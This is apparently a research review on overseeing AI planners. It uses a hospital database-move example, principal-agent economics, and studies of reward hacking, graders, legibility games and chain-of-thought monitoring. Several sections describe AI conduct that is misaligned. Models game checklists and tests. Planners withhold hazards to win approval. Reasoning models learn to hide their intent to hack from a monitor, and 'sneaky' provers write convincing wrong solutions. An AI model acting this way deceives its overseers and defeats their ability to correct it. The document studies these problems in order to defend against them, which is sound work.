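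Using a perfect checker at every tenth step mostly prevented the stalls, but preventing a collapse required one at every second step. The models usually kept the habit that fooled the faulty checker and learned to combine it with correct work. For the hospital, this suggests that fully auditing some proposals could help more than reading all of them slightly more carefully, although no audit of a plan is as reliable as checking a sum.

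*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) changes how a grader adds up its marks. The team trained Qwen3-4B on medical questions with a checklist in which each item earned points separately. They then used physician-written criteria, kept out of training, to measure whether answers got the main decision right. That score fell from 54.1 before training to 26.0 afterwards, even though the trained model covered more checklist items. When told "My baby has a fever", the trained model wrote almost 11,000 characters and met neither of the physicians' criteria for the case.

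The team then kept every item word for word but sorted the items into groups, and an answer earned a group's points only if it satisfied every item in the group. The held-out score rose to 34.9, recovering about a third of the loss. Grouping helps because meeting one item no longer guarantees points. If a group has three items and the model meets two of them half the time each, independently, then meeting the third earns the group's points only a quarter of the time. Under separate scoring, meeting the third always earns points, so easy items can make up for a missing decision.

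The improvement doesn't seem to come from stricter scoring. The team's full method scored 36.8 with all-or-nothing credit for each group and 36.3 with partial credit, while using a judge that gave one overall mark for the whole list gave 36.7. The full method also adds a clause to each group that cancels its points under some condition, such as delaying urgent care. Removing these clauses lowered the score only slightly, to 34.5. All the trained models scored below the untrained model's 54.1, although its answers covered fewer of the checklist items. Penalising the model for drifting from its original behaviour restored the score only when the penalty was strong enough to stop it learning, which resembles the contractor's fixed wage.

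More accurate judging has clearer benefits. Mahmoud and colleagues also had their panel rate overall quality on a seven-point scale without the rubric. After training with the weak judge, quality fell by 2.26 points on medical questions and 1.65 on science questions. With the strong judge, it fell by 0.95 and 0.31. In a programming experiment with only one run per judge, *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) found that a judge could accept most correct programs and still give poor training rewards. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) argues instead that training is robust to wrong rewards, though it doesn't identify which errors cause which results.

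There is less evidence on the effect of making the judge more suspicious. *OPD Before RL* (2026) describes a model that increasingly claimed to have met the grading criteria even when the requested derivation was missing, and a judge that sometimes gave it high marks. The team regraded the answers with a judge that gave no credit for such claims and had to quote supporting text. Regrading can reveal inflated scores, but it can't show how a model trained with the suspicious judge would behave. The paper also gives a reason to raise some standards. For 41.2 per cent of prompts, all eight of one trained model's answers earned full marks, so the checklist score no longer distinguished between them.

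Goel and colleagues ran the closest experiment on plans. They found that graders small enough to run on their own machines were too lenient, so they told the grader to list a plan's weaknesses before marking it. The grader also credited a criterion only if the relevant part of the plan met all seven general guidelines, such as having no overlooked flaws. Training a small planner this way raised the share of criteria its plans met from 12.0 to 29.7 per cent. Without the guidelines, the share rose to only 19.8 per cent.

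This is encouraging for stricter grading, but the stronger model that produced these percentages used the same guidelines the planner was trained on, which gave that planner an advantage. The team also didn't vary the approval bar. No known experiment trains planners at several approval bars and then measures how safe their plans are, so the effort example remains an untested prediction for plans.

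### What strictness costs the overseer

Goel and colleagues allotted 45 minutes for an expert to compare two short research plans, and their 300 comparisons came to 225 hours. Training needs far more verdicts. Each run in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* used 64 prompts, eight answers per prompt and 300 steps, or 153,600 answers, which would take one person about 58 years of full-time work at 45 minutes each. Developers therefore leave most of the grading to models, and a human overseer's strictness affects training only as far as those models reproduce it.

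A higher bar can also reduce scrutiny when a person approves plans for actual use, because she may have to read more plans in the same amount of time. Suppose the head of IT has eight hours a week for reviews and the hospital needs five approved plans. If she approves half of the plans she reads, she reads ten and has 48 minutes for each. If she approves one in five, she reads 25 and has about 19 minutes for each. If searching the test records takes 40 minutes, she has time to find the untested restore only under the lower bar.

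The plan generator also revises and resubmits rejected plans. If the reviewer has a 10 per cent chance of wrongly approving each draft of an unsafe plan, and her errors are independent, the chance that she approves at least one of five drafts is 41 per cent. Tiredness would make her more likely to err on the later drafts.

Holmstrom and Milgrom's argument applies to her as well. The hospital can easily count the plans she processes in a week but can't easily measure how carefully she reads them. If it judges her on the count, she has a reason to approve plans without reading them carefully. Since nineteen moves in twenty go smoothly, she would also rarely see any harm from doing so.

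In *The Oversight Game*, Overman and Bayati (2025) assume that an overseer must use attention selectively. They say people can unintentionally lose control of an AI system by coming to trust it more than they should, or because its decisions become too numerous or complex to oversee. In their model, an agent chooses at each step whether to act or ask, while a human chooses whether to trust it or check. In the simplest form of routine sign-off, the agent asks, the human trusts it, and the agent's original action goes ahead exactly as if it hadn't asked.

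Overman and Bayati prove that, under certain conditions on the agent's and the human's rewards, an agent that gains by acting more independently can't make the human worse off. One condition is that asking the human lowers the agent's reward. They also trained two language models to play the agent and the human on simulated tasks with risky tools, such as giving guests access to a smart lock. The model playing the agent learned to ask mostly at risky points, the model playing the human learned to check mostly at those points, and safety violations fell.

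The simulated human never gets tired, and the rewards include a penalty for safety violations. The head of IT can't apply that penalty to an untested restore until a move fails. The simulated human can intervene only when the agent asks, so a hospital that adopted this arrangement would save review time but would depend on the planner to flag the untested restore, which the silent version of the plan doesn't do.

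## Whether strict evaluation makes a planner disclose less

An overseer with little time depends on the planner to tell her about hazards such as the untested restore. If she is stricter, the planner might disclose more hazards, because leaving one out becomes riskier, or fewer, because each warning gives her a reason to reject the plan. Economists have studied a similar problem in company boards, which approve plans from a chief executive who knows more about the business than they do.

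### The chief executive and the board

In *A Theory of Friendly Boards*, Adams and Ferreira (2007) consider a board of directors that both advises the chief executive and monitors him, which here means overruling him when his preferred project isn't the best one for shareholders. The board does both jobs better when it is well informed, and much of its information comes from him. If he shares what he knows, he gets better advice, but the board overrules him more often. An independent board monitors him more strictly, so he may tell it less, and shareholders sometimes do better with a friendlier board.

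Adams and Ferreira's 2005 working paper of the same title sets out the model in four stages:

1. Shareholders choose the board's independence, I, between 0 and 1. A more independent board finds it less costly to go against the chief executive.
2. The chief executive learns which set of projects is worth considering. The board may not learn this on its own, in which case he decides whether to tell it.
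3. The board investigates and chooses how hard to monitor. It can identify the best project only if it knows which set to search.
4. If monitoring succeeds, the board picks the project. Otherwise the chief executive picks it after hearing the board's advice.

The manager's favourite project lies a distance g from the one that is best for shareholders, and keeping control is worth b to him. Each side also loses the square of the distance between the chosen project and the one it wants. Let v₀ be the variance of the best project, as he sees it, when the board knows nothing useful, and v₁ the smaller variance after an informed board has advised him. Some uncertainty remains because he knows the board has a reason to shade its advice towards the project it prefers.

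An uninformed board that takes over can remove only his bias, a gain of g². An informed board also removes the remaining uncertainty, a gain of g² + v₁. The board therefore overrules him with probability I·g² if it is uninformed and I·(g² + v₁) if it is informed. He tells it what he knows only if

v₀ − v₁ ≥ I·v₁·(b − v₁).

The left side is his gain from better advice. The right side is the extra chance of losing control, I·v₁, times his net loss if that happens. That loss is slightly less than b because he too benefits when the board making the decision is well informed. If he cares so little about control that b is below v₁, he tells any board everything.

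With g = 0.05 in the formulas, informed advice cuts the variance from 0.083 to 0.016. A chief executive who values control at 5 confides in a board only if its independence is at most 0.85, and one who values control at 10 does so only if it is at most 0.42. If he values control at less than about 4.2, he confides in every board. These values of control are far larger than the 0.067 he gains from advice. Even a fully independent board overrules a candid chief executive less than 2 per cent of the time, so candour rarely loses him a decision. The argument is therefore strongest where an overseer reacts sharply to what she learns.

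Shareholders who anticipate all this have to decide how independent to make the board. If the chief executive would confide in any board, they choose a fully independent one. If he wouldn't, they may make the board just friendly enough that he shares what he knows, or keep a tough board and accept that he won't. Adams and Ferreira conclude that making a board more independent is not enough to improve governance unless the board also gets better access to information.

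Another solution is to separate advising from monitoring. In Germany and some other countries, a management board advises the chief executive and a separate supervisory board monitors him. In the model, he always informs the advisers, because they can't overrule him, but he informs the supervisors only if b is no greater than v₁. This works only if the advisers don't pass on what he tells them to the supervisors.

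### How a planner differs from a chief executive

The hospital's head of IT is in much the same position as the board. She depends on the planner for information about the restore procedure, and she can use that information either to improve the plan or to reject it.

The planner's motives differ from a chief executive's. Adams and Ferreira suggest that a chief executive wants control because he may enjoy it, his subordinates may respect him less without it, and other companies may think less of him. In an earlier version of their model, he worried that the board would lower its opinion of his ability. A planner has no career or subordinates, and nothing in approval training requires it to value control for its own sake. But its reward for approval plays the same role in its decision about what to disclose, because admitting a hazard may cause it to lose that reward.

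Developers choose the size of that reward, whereas shareholders can do little to change a chief executive's love of control. The model also assumes that incentive pay has already done all it can. Developers can change the reward, restart the training and compare the results. They can also create practice cases in which they know exactly what the planner knew, for example by placing a record among its files showing that a restore was never tested.

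Such cases would help with a difficulty that Adams and Ferreira mention in a footnote. They assume that a contract punishing the chief executive for withholding information wouldn't work, because directors spend little time at the company and may not know what information they need. Sometimes the chief executive has learned nothing, and a board that can't tell ignorance from concealment would punish both. Developers who put the hazard in the files themselves know whether an omission was ignorance or concealment. But the practice cases would cover only the kinds of hazard that someone thought to include.

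In one respect, the planner has less reason than a chief executive to be open. The chief executive wants the project to go well, so he values good advice. A planner trained only on approval gains from the overseer's advice only if that advice raises its reward. Suppose it admits in a first draft that the restore is untested, and the head of IT tells it how to fix the problem. The second draft may score well, but under MONA the first draft earns only its own low rating. A chief executive in the same position, gaining nothing from advice or from a better-informed decision, would only lose control by disclosing, so he would always stay silent.

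A developer could restore the balance by giving the first draft some credit for the second draft's rating, but that would also bring back the incentive MONA removes, to plant flaws in early drafts. Rewards for the admission itself, covered in a later section, avoid this problem.

### When silence pays

The planner's incentive to hide a hazard depends on how likely the overseer is to find it and how likely she is to approve the plan with and without disclosure. In an invented example, the planner gets a reward of 1 for approval and 0 for rejection, and it has identified a hazard in its plan. If it doesn't disclose the hazard, the overseer finds it with probability 0.2 and rejects the plan. If she doesn't find it, she approves the plan with probability 0.9. The expected reward for staying silent is therefore 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72. If the planner discloses the hazard, she approves the plan with probability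 0.3, so the expected reward is 0.3.

So the planner loses 0.42 points on average by disclosing a hazard. To make disclosure the better choice, the overseer can take away F points whenever she finds a hazard that the planner concealed. The average reward for concealment is then 0.72 − 0.2F, which is less than the 0.3 for disclosure only if F is above 2.1, so the penalty must be more than twice the reward for approval.

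More generally, if s is the chance of finding the hazard, q the chance that a silent plan passes when she doesn't find it, and d the chance that a candid plan passes, disclosure pays when

F > (q(1 − s) − d)/s.

With q = 0.9 and d = 0.3, the required penalty falls quickly as her scrutiny improves:

| Chance of finding the hazard | Value of silence before any penalty | Penalty needed for disclosure to pay |
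|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.855 | above 11.1 |
| 0.1 | 0.81 | above 5.1 |
| 0.2 | 0.72 | above 2.1 |
| 0.4 | 0.54 | above 0.6 |
| 0.6 | 0.36 | above 0.1 |

Once she finds two hidden hazards in three, disclosure pays without any penalty.

In theory, a large penalty can substitute for scrutiny, but it gives training a noisier signal. Suppose the overseer finds one hazard in five and deducts 2.5 when she does, so that silence is worth 0.22 on average. A planner trying both silence and disclosure would need roughly 1,300 plans of each kind before the 0.08 advantage of disclosure amounted to two standard errors. If she instead found three hazards in five and deducted about 0.23, silence would still be worth 0.22, but about 350 plans of each kind would be enough. The rare large penalty also discourages everything done well in the plans she happens to check.

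She could also be suspicious of any plan that reports no hazards. If silent plans pass only 35 per cent of the time even when she finds nothing, silence has an expected value of 0.8 × 0.35 = 0.28, and disclosure is the better choice even with no penalty. But nearly two thirds of the plans that have nothing to disclose would also fail, and a planner could improve their chances by reporting an invented hazard.

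Raising the approval bar can make a planner disclose more or less. Suppose a higher bar lowers the silent plan's chance of approval from 0.9 to 0.8 and the candid plan's from 0.3 to 0.1. The penalty needed to deter silence rises from 2.1 to 2.7, so the stricter overseer makes silence more attractive. If the bar instead lowers the chances to 0.6 and 0.25, the penalty needed falls to 1.15. The effect depends on whether the candid plan loses more from the higher bar than the silent one does. In the hospital's invented ratings, the candid version scored 5 and the silent one 8, so raising the bar from 4 to 7 would reject the candid version and still approve the silent one.

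### Treating silence as bad news

The example treats the overseer's reaction to silence as fixed. In 1981, the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each showed that a sufficiently sceptical reader can get a sender to reveal everything it knows, without any penalty.

Suppose the hospital has rehearsed the restore many times, and the procedure worked in 50, 60, 70, 80 or 90 per cent of the rehearsals. All five rates are equally likely. The planner has the record and can attach it or leave it out, but can't forge it. The overseer rates a plan by the success rate she expects.

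If five planners had records of 50, 60, 70, 80 and 90, and the evaluator assumed that a plan with no record attached had the average rate of 70, the planners with records of 80 and 90 would do better by attaching them. The plans without records would then come from the planners at 50, 60 and 70, whose average is 60. Once the evaluator rates those plans at 60, the planner with a record of 70 also gains by attaching it. The average of the remaining two drops to 55, so the planner with a record of 60 does the same. Only the record of 50 stays hidden, and the evaluator can infer it.

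A planner under training wouldn't need to follow this reasoning. If the overseer consistently gave low ratings to plans without records, training would reinforce attaching good records first and then middling ones. This is the strongest theoretical reason to expect strictness to improve disclosure, but it depends on several assumptions.

The record has to be something the overseer can check. If an unsupported statement of the success rate were enough, every planner would claim 90 per cent and the claim would be uninformative. Adams and Ferreira use a 1982 result from Crawford and Sobel to describe how much unverifiable advice can convey when the two sides want somewhat different things. With g = 0.05, the board can usefully tell the chief executive only which of three ranges the best project lies in, and with g at 0.25 or more it can tell him nothing useful. A planner that gets the same reward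 for approval whether or not the plan is safe has even less reason to make its unsupported claims accurate.

The overseer must also be sure that the planner has the record. If no record exists half the time, a silent planner might be hiding a bad result or might have nothing to show, so the overseer can't assume the worst. In the same example, planners with records of 50 and 60 now do best to stay silent, because the average success rate among silent plans is about 66, higher than either record. Planners with records of 70 or more still attach them. The same difficulty led Adams and Ferreira to set aside contracts that punish silence.

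Above all, the overseer has to know what is missing. The head of IT can insist on a dated test record for the restore, and treat a plan without one as untested, because she has thought of the restore. She can't mark a plan down for omitting a hazard that has never occurred to her. Scepticism should therefore work better than a higher bar for the hazards she has thought of, but it gives a planner no reason to mention any others.

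### A higher bar on what the overseer believes

Emir Kamenica and Matthew Gentzkow's *Bayesian Persuasion* (2011) studies a sender who decides in advance what evidence a reader will see. It gives a second reason to expect strict evaluation to help.

Suppose 60 per cent of a planner's proposals are safe, and the overseer knows this. She approves a plan if, after reading the planner's report, she thinks the chance that it is safe is at least 0.8. With no information she would believe 0.6 and reject everything, so the planner has to tell her something. Its best policy is to give every safe plan a favourable report and to give the same report to a fraction x of the unsafe plans. After a favourable report, the chance of safety is

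0.6/(0.6 + 0.4x).

The planner can raise x to 0.375, where the probability that an approved plan is safe falls to 0.8. The overseer then approves 60 + 15 = 75 per cent of all plans. If she raises the threshold to 0.95, the planner has to reduce x to about 0.08, and she approves 63 per cent. Unsafe plans that she approves fall from 15 per cent to about 3 per cent of all plans. If the threshold had been 0.6 or lower, she would have approved every plan without learning anything.

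Here a stricter standard extracts more information, the opposite of the board model's result, partly because the defaults differ. In the board model, the chief executive keeps control unless the board manages to take it from him, so silence protects him. Silence leads to rejection in the persuasion model, because nothing goes ahead until the overseer is convinced. A hospital that requires an explicit yes looks more like the persuasion model. But if the head of IT is busy and signs whatever raises no alarm, the hospital is closer to the board model, whatever its rules require.

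The persuasion result also assumes that the bar applies to a probability of safety. The invented ratings of 8 and 5 aren't probabilities, and a planner can clear a bar on such ratings by presenting its plan well. The result also assumes that the planner commits to a way of reporting before it knows the facts of a particular case. A trained planner comes closer to this than a chief executive does, because its habits stay fixed between rounds of training.

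The assumption that the overseer knows the planner's reporting habits is harder to justify. Suppose she thinks a favourable report means a 95 per cent chance that the plan is safe, but the planner writes a favourable report for every plan. She approves everything, and 40 per cent of what she approves is unsafe. Raising her approval threshold from 0.8 to 0.95 changes nothing, because she still believes every plan meets it.

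An overseer can catch this mistake with some arithmetic. The probabilities of safety she assigns to the plans should average out to the share that are actually safe. If 60 per cent are safe, she can justifiably assign a probability of 0.8 or more to at most 75 per cent of them. If she requires 0.8 for approval and approves 90 per cent, she must be believing some reports too readily. The check requires an estimate of how many plans are safe, which she could get by fully auditing a random sample.

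### Penalising what a model writes down

None of these models settles how real planners respond, and no published experiment seems to have trained planners under overseers of different strictness and counted the hazards they disclosed. The closest evidence concerns chain of thought, the reasoning that many current language models write before answering. If a grader reads that reasoning and reduces the reward for cheating, a model that writes that it is about to cheat has disclosed something against its own interest.

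OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* describes monitoring a model's written reasoning as potentially far more effective than monitoring its actions and outputs alone. Monitorability is how well an observer can detect particular aspects of a model's behaviour, such as whether it will cause harm. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) gives the example of a model that states its intention to cheat, which is easier to monitor than one that leaves this out.

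Baker and colleagues at OpenAI tested what happens when a model's reasoning counts towards its reward, in *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (2025). They used a reasoning model that learned to do coding tasks and sometimes earned reward by making the tests pass without solving the problem. A second, weaker model monitored it for this and caught 95 per cent of the main hacks when it could read the reasoning, compared with 60 per cent when it saw only the actions.

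The team then made the monitor's verdict part of the reward, so the model lost reward when its reasoning revealed an intention to hack. With light training, the model became both more capable and better behaved. With heavier training, it still hacked at a significant rate, but its reasoning no longer revealed the intention, so the monitor stopped catching it. Baker and colleagues recommended not training strongly against the reasoning, and accepting some loss of performance and some continued misbehaviour to keep it readable.

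Baker and colleagues compared training with and without the pressure on the reasoning, so their result is better evidence than MONA's loan experiment, where agents hid nationality even when the penalty had the wrong sign.

Their result fits the calculation in the disclosure example. The monitor found most of the hacks because the model had written about them, so the model could avoid the penalty for detection either by not hacking or by not writing about it. Training reinforced whichever of these the model tried and was rewarded for. If detection had relied on something the model couldn't influence, such as a separate set of tests, the model could have avoided the penalty only by not hacking.

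The hospital would face the same choice if it trained its planner on what the planner admits. Deducting points whenever a proposal mentions an untested procedure would reduce such mentions, and possibly the number of untested procedures. Deducting points whenever the test records show an untested procedure, whether or not the proposal mentions it, would remove the incentive to omit it. The experiment covered only one laboratory's models and a few kinds of cheating on code, so it doesn't show how large each effect would be for plans. The models also behaved well at first and began concealing later in training, so an early check might have missed the problem.

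OpenAI also accidentally gave the language models that score transcripts access to the reasoning of its recent models during some of their training. It then looked for damage to monitorability. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* mostly agrees with OpenAI's analysis and finds the evidence that little harm resulted mostly reassuring. Redwood is an independent safety research group, and its review drew on discussions with OpenAI staff.

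The two findings need not conflict. Baker and colleagues penalised admissions of misbehaviour directly and trained hard on that penalty, whereas a grader that sees the reasoning while scoring something else may rarely lower a score because of an admission. The pressure to disclose less presumably depends on how often an admission changes the score. If so, a hospital that lets its grader see the planner's notes would have to measure how often this happens before concluding that no harm was done.

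### Keeping reasoning away from graders

OpenAI responded to the risk in late September 2026, when its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* set out initial guidelines for training its most capable models. A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that an activity is acceptably safe, and OpenAI calls such cases an aspiration that it is building towards. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* reports that, under one guideline, automated graders should not be able to see a model's step-by-step reasoning. This is a recommendation, and the article doesn't establish that every grader at OpenAI already works this way.

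The other guidelines in The Indian Express would instead have developers tune graders to penalise models that try to exploit their test environments. A live monitoring system would look for misaligned actions, alert someone on call and, if necessary, pause the model's run before it did harm. The monitor can stop the model without changing its reward.

This resembles the two boards in Adams and Ferreira's model, where the advisers hear everything because they have no power over the chief executive and don't talk to those who do. Unlike those advisers, a reader of the planner's reasoning can safely have the power to stop a run, provided the verdict doesn't feed into training. An approval-trained planner learns from its rewards, so it can't learn what to leave out from a rejection that never affects them.

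The hospital could copy the arrangement. Suppose the planner keeps working notes, and the notes mention that nobody has tested the restore. The head of IT rates the written proposal, and her rating trains the planner. A colleague reads the notes and can block tonight's move, but doesn't tell her why until she has submitted her rating. If the head of IT reads the notes first and lowers her rating because of them, she penalizes the planner for what it disclosed, which gives it a reason to write less in its notes.

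Developers could also introduce a slower version of the same pressure. If they abandon training runs in which the monitor raises many alarms and keep those in which it raises few, they are selecting for reasoning that doesn't set off the monitor, even if no reward depends on it. This pressure should be much weaker, because they would be choosing among perhaps dozens of runs, while a single run involves many thousands of rewards.

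Drori and colleagues (2025), in *Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought*, found that training can make a model's reasoning less revealing even when the monitor sees only the outputs. They suggest that a model that learns to write safe-looking answers may carry the habit over to its reasoning. Safe-looking reasoning may also make a safe-looking answer more likely, and rewarding the answer reinforces the reasoning that came before it. Their countermeasures reduced the problem but didn't remove the need to watch for it.

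How a model comes to reason also affects how useful its reasoning is as evidence. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) points out that when a developer merely prompts an ordinary language model to think aloud, its reasoning has been under the same pressure to look helpful and harmless as any other output. Working notes that no one has ever rated are therefore better evidence than an explanation the planner writes at the overseer's request, which is effectively part of the proposal.

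A planner's written reasoning may become less informative even if developers don't grade it. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (November 2026) examined two indirect measures of this risk, which were how well a model can solve problems without writing out its reasoning and how far it can control what its written reasoning contains. Base models that predicted text better were also better at reasoning without writing it down, and some architecture changes improved this ability too. Reinforcement learning and training on text from other models could increase a model's control over its written reasoning. OpenAI calls both measures imperfect but concludes that models will become harder to monitor through their written reasoning as they become more intelligent.

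*Astra is hard to monitor*, a critical commentary, quotes safety documentation reporting that the reasoning of OpenAI's model Astra contained less incriminating information about its misbehaviour than that of earlier models. The quoted passage doesn't attribute this decline to penalties on reasoning, so it isn't further evidence for the effect that Baker and colleagues found. The decline does mean that an overseer who finds fewer hazards mentioned in a newer planner's notes can't assume that the plans have become safer or that her own strictness caused the change.

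OpenAI now measures monitorability during training as well as before release. It also relies more on isolating a model from outside systems during training, when the model's behavior is less certain. The equivalent safeguard for the hospital is a rehearsal that includes the restore, because a rehearsal doesn't depend on what the planner includes in its proposal and notes.

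## Training planners to write plans that overseers can check

A rehearsal can show whether a database move works, but many plans are too large or slow to rehearse, so someone has to approve them from the written proposal. Developers can make that easier by training the planner to write plans that an overseer can check, a property researchers call legibility.

A plan is legible to an overseer if, in the time available, they can correctly judge whether it is safe and sound. The same plan can therefore be legible to one overseer and not to another. For example, a plan that depends on the test records is legible to the hospital's head of IT only if she has time to search them.

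She has to judge unsound plans correctly as well as sound ones. Let a be the share of sound plans that she approves and b the share of unsound plans that she approves. If she sees equal numbers of each, her accuracy is

(a + 1 − b)/2.

An overseer who approves every plan has a = b = 1 and an accuracy of one half. Better writing makes plans more legible only if it widens the gap between a and b.

Researchers have not agreed on how to define legibility. *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models* (Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito, 2026) lists earlier studies that tested whether a person could follow a model's reasoning, or used an AI judge to look for meaningless text. *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (Kirchner, Chen and colleagues, 2024) measured how accurately people with little time judged whether a solution was correct. Of these methods, only measuring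 accuracy would expose a plan that reads smoothly but hides a fault.

Legibility is easy to confuse with four other good qualities. The hospital's plan could have any of them and still mislead the head of IT about the untested restore:

- Readable. The silent version fits on one page, in plain sentences with a clear timetable. She understands all of it and learns nothing about the missing test.
- Persuasive. The plan describes forty hospitals that made the same move without trouble. This is accurate, but none of the forty had to go back to its old system. The passage would reassure her equally if the restore had failed every test.
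- Complete. The plan runs to 600 pages and includes every test record the hospital holds. The log for the restore procedure, on page 412, is blank, and she has an hour.
- Carried out as written. The plan is a script of 4,000 commands, and a tool will run exactly those commands. One of them restores the old system from a folder that staff emptied in the spring. The script is a perfect guide to what will happen, but she can't read it.

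A legible version of the bad plan could be short and ugly. If the planner writes that nobody has tested the rollback and links to the blank log, the overseer can open the log and correctly reject the plan within five minutes.

### Training a writer against a weaker checker

Kirchner and colleagues, then at OpenAI, tried to train a model directly for legibility, using school maths problems with known answers. In a prover-verifier game, a large model, the prover, writes solutions, and a smaller model, the verifier, scores how likely each one is to be correct. The verifier stands in for a person who is less capable than the model they oversee.

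An instruction tells the prover which of two roles to play. The helpful prover should write correct solutions that the verifier accepts, while the sneaky prover should write wrong solutions with flaws subtle enough that the verifier accepts them too. The aim is a verifier that accepts the helpful prover's correct solutions (completeness) and rejects every wrong solution, whichever role produced it (soundness).

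The reward depends first on how convincing a solution is. For each problem, the team shifts the verifier's scores for a batch of solutions so that they average zero. A solution that scores below average gets a reward of −1, whether or not it is correct. A solution that scores above average gets its shifted score if it fits the prover's role and the negative of that score if it doesn't. For example, a helpful prover's solution with a shifted score of 1.5 gets 1.5 if it is right and −1.5 if it is wrong, so the helpful prover is penalized more for a very convincing mistake than for an unconvincing one.

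Each round of training starts by training a fresh verifier on a mixture of solutions, half of them correct, from the original model and from the provers of earlier rounds. A fresh prover then trains against that verifier. Only the old solutions, including the old tricks, carry over to the next round.

The team also proved that if the verifier fixes its rule first and the prover responds as well as possible, the game is in equilibrium exactly when completeness and soundness hold. If any wrong solution passed, the sneaky prover would use it, and the verifier would do better with a stricter rule. The proof assumes that some rule perfectly separates right from wrong solutions and that the verifier can adopt it. These assumptions may not hold for real networks or for people.

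For comparison, the team trained a prover on correctness alone. It became very accurate, but its solutions grew longer, solved each question in several ways and eventually became largely unintelligible. People with 45 seconds per solution judged them less accurately and more slowly than the original model's, especially on questions that the model often got wrong, where an overseer's judgement matters most.

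Over the rounds of the game, the helpful prover became more accurate, and people judged its solutions faster and more accurately. By the end, its solutions were as legible as the original model's and far more often correct. This result is based on 15,983 judgements by paid workers, who saw correct and incorrect solutions in equal proportion and never learned whether they had judged correctly.

The wrong solutions in that study came from the helpful prover, so the errors were unintended. The evidence on deliberate deception is much weaker. In a pilot with ten people, accuracy in judging the sneaky prover's solutions fell as the rounds went on, but everyone saw the early rounds first, over a month, so practice or fatigue may have affected the results. One late sneaky solution correctly adds up 1,150 square feet of wall, divides by the 400 that a gallon of paint covers, gets 3.25 instead of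 2.875, and rounds up to four gallons when three would be enough.

The size of the verifier also mattered. Training worked when the verifier had between a thousandth and about a sixtieth of the prover's computing power. When it had only a ten-thousandth, training became unstable, perhaps because the verifier was too weak to check anything. When the two had equal computing power, the verifier didn't become harder to fool, and the provers wrote accurate but poorly legible solutions. The team suspects that a prover can predict the mistakes of a verifier very similar to itself.

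### Later work on legible reasoning

Kirchner and colleagues suggested having one model solve the problem and another rewrite the solution for the reader. Kim and Lee (2026) built this in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*. They trained a solver only for correctness and froze it. They then trained a second model, the translator, to rewrite the solver's solutions so that a weaker verifier could check them, while keeping the solver's answer. If that answer is wrong, the translator loses reward for making it convincing.

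The translator kept the solver's answer 99.8 per cent of the time. Its accuracy on test problems was 56.9 per cent, compared with 57.0 per cent for the solver and 22.3 per cent for a model trained with an ordinary prover-verifier game. The ordinary prover may have scored lower partly because it had no room to reason before writing its proof. Kim and Lee ran no tests with human readers, so the experiment shows that translation can preserve accuracy but not whether it helps people.

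Roytburg and colleagues measured something closer to usefulness by giving weak models the opening part of a stronger model's reasoning and recording how often they could finish the problem. Among twelve open models, the most accurate, GPT-OSS-120B, ranked eleventh for usefulness to weaker ones. Accuracy and usefulness had a modest negative correlation across models (−0.39), with clear exceptions such as Kimi-K2-Thinking, which ranked first for usefulness and tied for third in accuracy.

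Shorter outputs weren't always more useful. Gemma-3-12B wrote about 690 tokens (word fragments) per problem and ranked seventh, while OpenReasoning-32B wrote about 5,700 and ranked second. A word limit may therefore not make plans legible, though these results don't show that long plans are better for a busy person.

That comparison included only reasoning that had led to a correct answer, so the ranking measures how well the reasoning guides a weaker model, not how well it exposes errors. The measure helped predict whether weak monitors could verify solutions in maths and logic, but it was less helpful where the reasoning depended on facts, as it mostly does in a hospital plan.

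The theory of interactive proofs, which inspired these games, assumes a verifier that carries out its checks reliably. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) cautions that a person may misjudge even a check that someone has set out for her, and that an honest model may answer a fair question badly.

A verifier of a maths problem has all the information it needs to work out the answer and lacks only ability, as Kirchner and colleagues point out. The hospital's head of IT also lacks information. Suppose the planner writes the same proposal for two hospitals, only one of which has tested its restore. A head of IT who reads only the proposal must give both the same verdict, and one verdict will be wrong. No amount of training against a verifier that sees only the text can fix this. The verifier has to see the hospital's records too, and the plan has to direct it to the relevant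 record.

### Plans with required parts

Instead of asking only for the date and result of the last restore test, a hospital can require set entries for every step, so that the overseer knows where to look. For each step of the move, it might ask for a precondition, a test, a way back and a commitment that staff can later compare with what happened. For the step that copies the records, the planner's entries could look like this:

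| Part | The planner's entry | What the overseer can check |
|---|---|---|
| Precondition | A full backup finished less than two hours earlier | The backup log |
| Test | Both databases hold the same number of records, and 200 sampled patients match | The comparison report |
| Way back | Staff return to the old system; date and result of the last trial | The trial's record |
| Commitment | If the counts differ at 3 a.m., staff start the return and run nothing else | The log of commands, after the move |

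Each entry refers to something that exists outside the proposal, and an empty entry for the last trial is visible at once.

Two September 2026 papers test parts of this idea. *AUDITPLAN* (Jampani, Mishra and Ekbal, 2026) trained small language models to commit to a short hidden "plan" before they answer. This plan is a record about the user's prompt, not a series of actions. It labels the prompt as harmless, a jailbreak (an attempt to get the model to break its safety rules) or an attempt to extract secret instructions. It names an action, such as answering or refusing, and lists constraints. Simple programs check that the record has the right format, that the label and action suit the prompt, and that the answer matches the action.

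The main part of the reward depends on the record and the answer together:

| | Safe answer | Unsafe answer |
|---|---|---|
| Correct record | +2 | −2 |
| Wrong record | −0.5 | 0 |
| Malformed record | 0 | 0 |

Jampani and colleagues compared this rule with one that added separate scores for the record and the answer. In a three-billion-parameter model, 11.6 per cent of jailbreaks succeeded under the joint rule and 24.0 per cent under the sum. The joint rule also led the model to refuse fewer harmless requests, 2.0 per cent against 11.0 per cent. A version trained on answers alone refused 15.6 per cent of harmless requests, apparently because it had learned to refuse whenever in doubt.

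Answers matched the committed action only 80 per cent of the time, up from 65 per cent under the sum. The team doesn't claim that the record shows how the model actually reaches its answer.

The right-hand column of the reward table shows a general weakness of commitments. A model that answers unsafely loses 2 points if it identified the threat correctly and nothing if it mislabelled it. Jampani and colleagues add separate rewards for safe answers and correct labels, which should offset this. They can do so because they know the correct label for every training prompt. The hospital wouldn't know the right entry for every plan, so if it punished broken commitments, the planner could respond by committing to less.

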